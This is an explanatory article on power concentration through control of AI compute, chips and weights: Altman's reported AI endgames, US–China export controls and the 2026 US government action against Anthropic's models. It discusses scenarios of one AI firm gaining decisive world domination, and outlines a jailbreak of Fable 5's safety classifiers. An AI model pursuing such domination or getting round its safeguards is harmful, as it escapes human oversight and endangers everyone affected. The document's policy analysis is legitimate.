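# Concentration of Power Through Control of Frontier AI Compute and Hardware

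## What control of AI compute means and what power it might give

Compute is the capacity to train and run AI systems, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A fairly small number of companies and states control most of the compute behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. How much power, if any, this control gives them over everyone else is a question in economics and international politics as well as in AI safety. The heads of the largest AI companies now discuss it as a practical matter.

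In mid-October 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, talked to his staff about how the development of superintelligence might end. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk on October 19. The article is paywalled, but its public summary confirms that Altman described three proposals the industry had discussed, and its headline mentions a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). The details below come from other outlets' accounts of the article, which relied on two unnamed people.

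The fullest account comes from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, set out the outcomes:

- An international inspectorate would enforce safety standards on AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes.
- A merged international project would combine the main labs, or channel their work through one institution, and supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who about a decade ago proposed an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory.
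- One firm would reach AI that improves itself, grow rich on it, and use the money to strip every other developer of compute. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman reportedly favoured the inspectorate. He said of the outcome in which one company dominates its rivals, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He reportedly included it only for completeness, though some employees took it as a dig at the rival lab Anthropic.

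The label is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. As 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) pointed out, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 about burning all GPUs to illustrate how drastic an act it would take to stop others from building dangerous AI. He said he did not advocate it, partly because finding and destroying the world's GPUs would require capabilities that nobody knows how to control. In Altman's version, the firm gets so far ahead economically that nobody else can obtain chips, and it does so without sabotage.

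Altman also told staff that OpenAI must decide within a year which outcome to push for, and that it could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. Both the inspectorate and the merger need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, so in practice OpenAI keeps competing while it waits. The inspectorate is also the outcome that would keep OpenAI in business as an independent developer. That doesn't make Altman's preference for it insincere. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, already called for something like an IAEA for the largest AI efforts and mentioned a joint government project as another possibility. But his ranking of the outcomes deserves the same skepticism as any competitor's, because his company has a stake in which one is chosen.

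### How chips become labour

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, and later stages reward the model for completing tasks. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of AI accelerators, the chips designed for these calculations, for weeks or months.

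Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the i-th actual token the probability pᵢ, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter scores 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. The measure has recently become politically important. OpenAI wants AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company backs perplexity as the common measure and calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ".

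To run a trained model, the operator loads its weights into the memory of a group of accelerators, and each new token requires another pass through them. Moving the weights from memory to the processor is often the slowest step. Once they are there, the chip can apply them to many conversations or tasks at once, each with its own small working memory, so running fifty copies costs far less than fifty times as much as running one.

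By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in three months. At the same efficiency, the same chips could run the model on 60 trillion tokens over the next three months. Running a model is usually less efficient than training it, so the actual total would usually be lower. Even if it were much lower, anyone with the hardware to train a frontier model could also run a great many copies of it.

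If eight chips could serve 50 copies of a model at once, a million chips, or 125,000 groups of eight, would serve 6.25 million copies. Both inputs are assumptions and don't describe a particular system. If a larger model needed 80 chips to serve 50 copies, the total would fall to 625,000.

Copies can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a human employee works about 40, so 6.25 million copies would equal about 26 million full-time employees if each copy worked as fast and as well as a person. If the owner reserves half the chips for training, and half of what the remaining copies produce is useless, the equivalent falls to about 6.6 million. These are also assumptions, and the estimate changes in proportion to each.

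*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project at 130,000 and Amazon's at 1.5 million. At the assumed 6.25 copies per chip, 20,800 chips would match the Manhattan Project's headcount and 240,000 would match Amazon's. Matching headcount overstates what the copies could do, because many of Amazon's workers move boxes, and the Manhattan Project needed reactors and uranium plants as well as physicists. Copies of one model also miss the same things, so the millionth copy adds less than the tenth.

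80,000 Hours concludes from the comparison that an owner of compute may be able to do something very large without persuading a great many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Such persuasion has been necessary so far because people can refuse, leak or leave.

### Chips, data centres and weights

Someone can control AI through its chips, its data centres or its model weights, and each gives a different kind of control.

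Chips are scarce physical objects, and their production depends on a small number of suppliers. A supplier can refuse to sell them, or its government can block the sale. After the sale, whoever has the chips can use them.

Data centres combine chips with buildings, electricity, cooling and networks. They can't be moved, so the state where they are located can regulate, tax or seize them. Many AI developers rent their compute, so the provider can cut off their access, which a chip seller can't do.

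Weights are a file that may cost a fortune to make but almost nothing to copy, so control over them depends on secrecy and security. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, permanently gives up that control. On the assumptions above, a thief with stolen weights and eight chips can run 50 copies, while the owner with a million chips can run 6.25 million. Weights are worth rather little as a source of labour without the compute to run them, but someone with compute who lacks good weights can still run whatever open-weight model is available. This asymmetry is a large part of why proposals to govern AI so often focus on compute. OpenAI argued in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that an international authority could work.

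### Three strengths of power

There are at least three levels of power between a company controlling something everybody needs and that company being able to rule the world. People arguing about AI and power often go straight from the first to the second.

*Denial* is the ability to withhold an input that others need and cannot replace in time. The time they need to find a substitute is a fair measure of this ability. Denial can stop a rival's project, but it doesn't enable the holder to do anything new, and it gives the rival a strong reason to develop its own source.

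*Outperformance* is the ability to do better than any rival at important activities, such as research, trade or war, while those rivals can still resist, join forces or catch up. Leading firms and great powers are normally in this position. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, so even a very large commercial lead starts from a small share of the world economy.

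*Domination* means that no coalition of the others could resist. The usual term for this is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014) and defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This requires more than destructive power, since several states can destroy much of the world with nuclear weapons but none dominates it. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from any existing or future attack. It adds that the threshold depends on the era, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now.

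In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group, readers of Bostrom's book debated how outperforming others could lead to domination, and their exchange still covers most of the disagreement. They started with an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. (A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, and the world then produced about $80 trillion a year.) Another participant thought the requirement was too strong, because a project would only need to outmatch the part of the world that matters, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, and might steal wealth faster than others create it.

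Christiano's answer to the theft scenario matters most for compute. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to someone with soldiers than to seize other people's. Data centres seem vulnerable to this because they are large, fixed and dependent on a power supply. But he accepted that if capacity for AI research abruptly went from a minor asset to the main one, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and dangerous only if it happened fast and took others by surprise. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement, and on how many people see it coming.

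The reading group's historical cases support the same point. One participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others objected that disease greatly weakened the Aztecs and Incas and that many of their local enemies joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered years later that an AI would have local allies too. Both sides seem right, and together they make the definition more precise. The Spaniards never had to defeat the coalition that could have stopped them, because they had recruited part of it.

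The firm that melts everyone's GPUs would need all three strengths. It would first have to outperform its rivals by enough to earn overwhelming wealth, then use that wealth to deny them compute by buying it up or cutting it off, and finally keep its position while governments, chipmakers and competitors tried to reverse this. Money alone would not be enough for the last stage, because a chipmaker can refuse to sell to a single customer and a government can send troops to a data centre. The scenario therefore assumes either that the firm's AI has given it something close to military superiority or that the government with the troops supports it.

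### To whom the holders answer

How much power an actor has is a separate question from how accountable it is. An actor is accountable to people who can find out what it is doing, overrule it, and remove it if necessary. A company may be accountable to its board, its shareholders and the courts of its home country, but hardly at all to people abroad whom its systems affect. An elected government is accountable to its voters, and an international body is accountable to its member states, some of which are not accountable to their own citizens.

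A group's power also differs from that of any person within it. When the reading group discussed whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, KatjaGrace observed that even if the country could have done so, any small group inside the project would have found it hard. The bombs needed crews, factories and a chain of command. Copies of a model may need far fewer people, so an AI company's internal rules can matter as much as its share of the world's chips.

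Accountability can also weaken as this power grows. 80,000 Hours argues that democratic governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If AI companies came to supply most of the government's revenue, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. The same guide lists reasons power might not become so concentrated. There may be no intelligence explosion, or it may fizzle out and let those behind catch up, and commercial competition may keep strong models widely available.

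Altman drew a similar contrast in his statement *Our principles* (April 2026), quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, between power in the hands of "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" and power that people hold in a decentralised way. The outcomes he described to his staff do not fit this contrast well. A merger of the labs would end the race by creating a single developer and, as 虎嗅网 remarked, would move the struggle for power from the market into the institution. It would also remove the competition that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) says helps prevent a concentration of power.

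An inspectorate would leave several developers in business, and its value would depend on its powers over them. 虎嗅网 asked whether inspectors could enter a lab, examine an unreleased model and order a delay, and found no answer in the reported talk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia worry instead that heavy rules would burden newer developers and entrench the leaders. In its November post, OpenAI asks every lab to accept common limits and to prove its safeguards before passing each one. Constantin noted that the post does not specify who would check that the labs comply or what would happen to one that did not.

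## The chip supply chain and US export controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep the most powerful AI accelerators out of China. No government has made a larger attempt to deny a rival compute, and this one has gone on long enough to have results. Export controls legally require government permission before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign person or country. They work only when the buyer has no other supplier, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how many suppliers there are at each step in making an accelerator.

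### From minerals to models

To make an accelerator, chipmakers first need wafers of very pure silicon and small amounts of other materials, such as the metal gallium, a trace by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Lithography machines then use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. Factories in Taiwan, mainly those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), use these machines to make most of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculations.

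High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, supplies data faster to the logic chip, which would otherwise be idle much of the time. Advanced packaging mounts the logic chip and its memory side by side on a densely wired base to form an accelerator. Nvidia designs most accelerators and pays other companies to manufacture them. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them to developers, who train models and sell access to them.

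The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step of the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index adds up the squared market shares of all suppliers, so HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is each supplier's share as a fraction. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100 points, a firm with 10% contributes 100, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a score of 8,100 is equivalent to about 1.2 firms. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

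| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic chips | Taiwan, 92% | no score |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | no score |
| Cloud | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
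| Frontier-model usage | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

These are Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026. Two steps have no score because only the leader's share was available, but the formula still gives a minimum. For example, Nvidia's 86% share alone contributes 7,396 points. The model developers at the bottom of the table have far more competitors than the suppliers above them, although public debate about AI monopolies mostly concerns the developers.

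The table compares ASML and TSMC, which are single firms, with China, whose 99% share of gallium could come from many competing refiners. Comparing them makes sense here only because Beijing can block all of those refiners' exports at once by refusing licences.

The score for model usage needs the most care because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to many different models, and leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from a lab. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, against 33% for American models. Developers choose a model for its price as well as its quality, and a cheap model is good enough for much routine work, so these shares don't show that China had the best models. The low score is decent evidence that buyers of ordinary AI have alternatives, but almost no evidence about how many firms could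 build the most capable system.

Akimitsu also measures concentration in the model layer by counting releases. The score by firm is around 490, which is very competitive, so customers have many firms to choose from. The score by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all frontier models now come from the United States or China and are therefore subject to one of two governments.

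### Losing an input or paying more for it

Akimitsu argues that for inputs at the start of the chain, the danger from a monopolist is losing the supply altogether, rather than the usual concern of higher prices. A rise in an input's price increases a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But if the maker could get no gallium, it could not produce the chip at all.

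The argument works well for minerals but less well for later stages of the supply chain. Hardware is the largest part of a data centre's full cost, so both a price increase and a refusal to sell affect Nvidia's customers.

Akimitsu cites a more general objection from the economist Carl Shapiro, that concentration is not in itself market power. A firm may have a large share because it is efficient, and may still be unable to raise prices if competitors can enter easily or its buyers are powerful. Akimitsu replies that he drew each market around a single step for which buyers have no ready substitute. That seems right for EUV machines, which only one company sells. It is less convincing for gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce it and stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and Western alumina refineries could recover it by adding equipment to plants that already run.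 Lithography and gallium have nearly the same score, yet a customer who was cut off could replace gallium much sooner. The index counts suppliers but can't measure how long it would take to create a new one, which decides whether denial works.

### Who owns the compute

Comparisons of compute usually convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second, at 8-bit precision, by those of Nvidia's H100. The result ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of chips that are weak in either.

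American companies own the largest AI data centers. According to the research group Epoch AI, Google's site at Papillion was the world's largest in August 2024, with computing capacity equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips. Elon Musk's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 by February 2025, and an Amazon site built for Anthropic reached 300,000 that June. Microsoft and Meta have also held the record, which has doubled about every seven months. Often one company owns a site and another uses it. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and its direct competitor Anthropic as the user.

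Comparisons of national computing capacity are only estimates. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one. The true ratio is hard to determine, partly because Chinese companies also use rented chips abroad and smuggled chips.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

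The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia slowed their data exchange to get under the second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and the Dutch government followed with similar controls. The AI Now Institute noted in its 2023 guide to compute that ASML then needed permission even to repair certain machines that Chinese factories already owned.

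On October 17, 2023, the US government dropped the data-exchange test and began judging chips by their total processing performance, with a further test of performance per unit of area. The change ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had roughly 15% of the H100's calculating speed but more memory. The H20 was poor for training but good for running finished models, for which fast memory often matters more than calculating speed. In December 2024, the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory, mainly to stop Chinese firms from building good accelerators.

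The United States then began to reverse its export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May. The Trump administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then promised in July to license them. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of essential supply-chain materials.

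Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that it sold none in China. The American ban caused most of that drop, but demand was weak afterwards because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

The largest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the first rule had banned, and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis opposing such sales, estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) analysed rolling back the licences as one option, so they were apparently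 still in place then.

All these rules governed where chips could be shipped. A Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in, say, Malaysia, and no chip would ever enter China. The BIS (2026) announcement of November 15 introduced a rule against this. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. According to the law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and made three main changes:

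- Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, because of the risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying American companies operating there are exempt, but the seller has to report them.
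- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted companies.

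BIS did not write the new rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS's own announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this had never happened before. If the reports about Megaspeed are accurate, the company that the controls restrict had enough influence over the agency enforcing them to delay a case for months. A chokepoint gives power to both the government that regulates it and the firm that occupies it, whose interests sometimes differ.

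The rule also does not restrict Chinese models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) pointed out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A company in Brazil can download Chinese weights and run them on American chips, and restricting Chinese firms' access to compute would not obviously prevent this. Whether a government can restrict access to a finished model is a separate question, which the US dispute with Anthropic has tested.

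### What the controls have done to China's compute

The clearest physical evidence comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

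Huawei Horinger, one of China's largest sites, has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is now the world's largest. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger passed 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, two years after Google's Papillion site held the world record with the same amount. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

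A single site is a poor measure of a country's computing power, because China could spread its chips over many smaller ones, but Huawei's sales figures support the same conclusion. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they total about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or about 60% of Colossus 2's computing power.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, September 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, giving it about as much memory as Nvidia, it would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips would do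 nine times as much computing per gigabyte. Huawei's factories are limited to older manufacturing processes because they can't buy EUV machines. Huawei plans to work around this by stacking logic circuits vertically, but won't use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

Demand in China for Huawei's AI chips already exceeds what the company can make. Huawei shelved plans to sell the chips abroad in September 2026 for that reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

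Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022. China would probably have less compute than the United States today even with free trade in chips, although it could have bought enough to close the gap. The controls on lithography and memory seem to have done the most lasting damage, because they limit what China can make for itself and the US government has reversed them less often than the rules on finished chips.

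### Why the models are closer than the chips

China's models are not nearly as far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's October article *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in one dangerous field. Wang put American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months. The estimates measure slightly different things, and none can include unreleased models.

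The gap in compute can also be measured in months. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a sevenfold difference takes ln 7 / ln 3.3 years to grow, or about 20 months. So China is perhaps 20 months behind in compute and three to nine months behind in models. The gap in models might be smaller for at least four reasons.

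American compute is divided among several competing labs, and much of it is used to serve customers, so no lab trains a model with all of it. To match one frontier model, a Chinese lab needs only enough compute for one comparable training run and the experiments leading up to it.

A lab also needs fewer resources to follow than to lead. A lab that comes second knows which methods worked and can skip many of the experiments that failed. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Ahmed lists an American crackdown on distillation among the pressures now facing Chinese labs.

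Estimates of how many chips China can manufacture understate the compute its labs have been able to use, because the labs also use American chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The situation has started to change, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* described Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train them.

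Each step up in model performance tends to take a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a lab with a seventh of a rival's compute may be only one or two steps behind.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, but they imply different outcomes. If rented and smuggled chips have kept Chinese labs close, the November 2026 rule should widen the gap within a year or two, provided the government enforces it. If distillation matters most, better protection of American models would widen it more than any chip rule. And if the main reason is that followers learn from leaders, the gap may stay at a few months whatever the US government does.

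### Whether the gap will last

Parrack thinks the compute advantage will matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, more compute will mean more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. It will also mean more AI workers in the economy and possibly in the military. On this view, a lead of a few months in models understates the American advantage, because a country that could run nine times as many copies of an equally good model would still be far ahead.

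This argument concerns future systems, and Parrack considers several ways it might fail. For instance, export controls could break down, or China could pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If a ninefold American advantage were split evenly among five competing companies, each would have less than twice China's total.

The table gives Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times larger US compute would be in 2030 than the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two outcomes for Chinese chipmaking.

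| US policy | China's chip production stays weak | China's chip production grows well |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent compute through large US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with H200 licences withdrawn | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes an enormous difference if China can't make its own chips and a modest one if it can. The effectiveness of the controls on chips therefore depends largely on the controls on chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent course between the two policies, because Washington fears retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

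The best argument against strict controls is that they give China a reason to build what it would otherwise buy. Huang and others in the industry have long argued this, and add that a China running on American chips would depend on American suppliers. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H20 weakens the claim about dependence, since China evidently prefers to avoid it. The claim about incentives is stronger, but Chinese firms have had a strong reason to replace Nvidia since 2022, and a few more restrictions probably add little to it. For now, shortages of memory and lithography machines limit them more than a lack of motivation does.

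Limited electricity could narrow the US lead over China in AI compute, because the US can't use chips it can't power. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, while China has abundant energy for its data centres. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) warn in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

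### What China can withhold

China has also used its own chokepoints. It required licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. In April 2025, China began to license exports of several rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products. It announced much broader rare earth controls in October. A month later, as part of a trade truce, it suspended both the broader controls and the ban on gallium and germanium sales, initially for a year.

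Commerce Secretary Lutnick's explanation for the H20 reversal is the best evidence that this leverage works. The United States blocked the chip on national security grounds and allowed it again within three months, and Lutnick said the reversal was meant to get materials shipped. He may have exaggerated how little choice he had, because he was defending an unpopular decision. But Rhodium Group also expects fear of Chinese retaliation to restrain future American policy.

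How long the leverage lasts depends on the material. Akimitsu compared where minerals are found with where they are refined and concluded that most of this concentration is man-made and that alternatives could be built. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. One estimate he cites is that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as is currently produced. Companies in at least six countries have announced recovery projects since 2023.

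Rare earths are a harder case. China holds about half of the known reserves but does 90% of the processing, and magnets made without rare earths are only about a tenth as strong as those made with them. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and Chinese competitors can cut their prices until a new refinery fails. Akimitsu suggests protecting new refineries with guaranteed purchases or a minimum price, and stockpiling for the years before they open. Tungsten has similar problems.

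American export controls slow China's growth in AI over several years, while China's own controls could stop Western factories much sooner. But the longer Beijing uses its controls, the more reason other countries have to pay for alternatives, so the controls are better suited to winning a concession in a negotiation than to holding back American AI permanently.

Beijing is now preparing to control exports of AI technology as well as materials. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler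 licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The draft looks like weak leverage over the United States for now, because American labs have better models and China cannot recall the weights it has already released. It could matter more to everyone else, because companies around the world rely on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and which nobody can switch off. If Beijing licensed the next generation strictly, those companies would keep the models they had already downloaded but would need permission to use better ones.

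## The US government against Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off access to two finished AI models from Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. The government had previously applied export controls to AI mostly by restricting chips. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The two disputes are the best evidence so far of what a government can do to an AI company on its own territory and how the company can respond.

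### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

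The rules for such releases were unsettled. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the government acted against his company.

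At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

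*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarised how David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, explained the government's export control. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export control a reluctant last resort. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

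In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could still use Kimi because the Commerce Department had no way to withdraw it.

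Anthropic ran these tests itself. The results suggest that the demonstration was harmless, but officials also had to consider whether someone could have extended the method to reach abilities that only Mythos 5 has, which the tests don't rule out. Anthropic denied that this had happened and said that government researchers who tested the safeguards found them extraordinarily strong. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a much broader jailbreak in a brief test before the launch, so it was reasonable to worry about the safeguards in general.

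The government's choice of target is harder to defend. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the order as vindication of his earlier break with Anthropic. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert formerly in the Trump administration, found it absurd to favour exporting advanced chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models. Others, including the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

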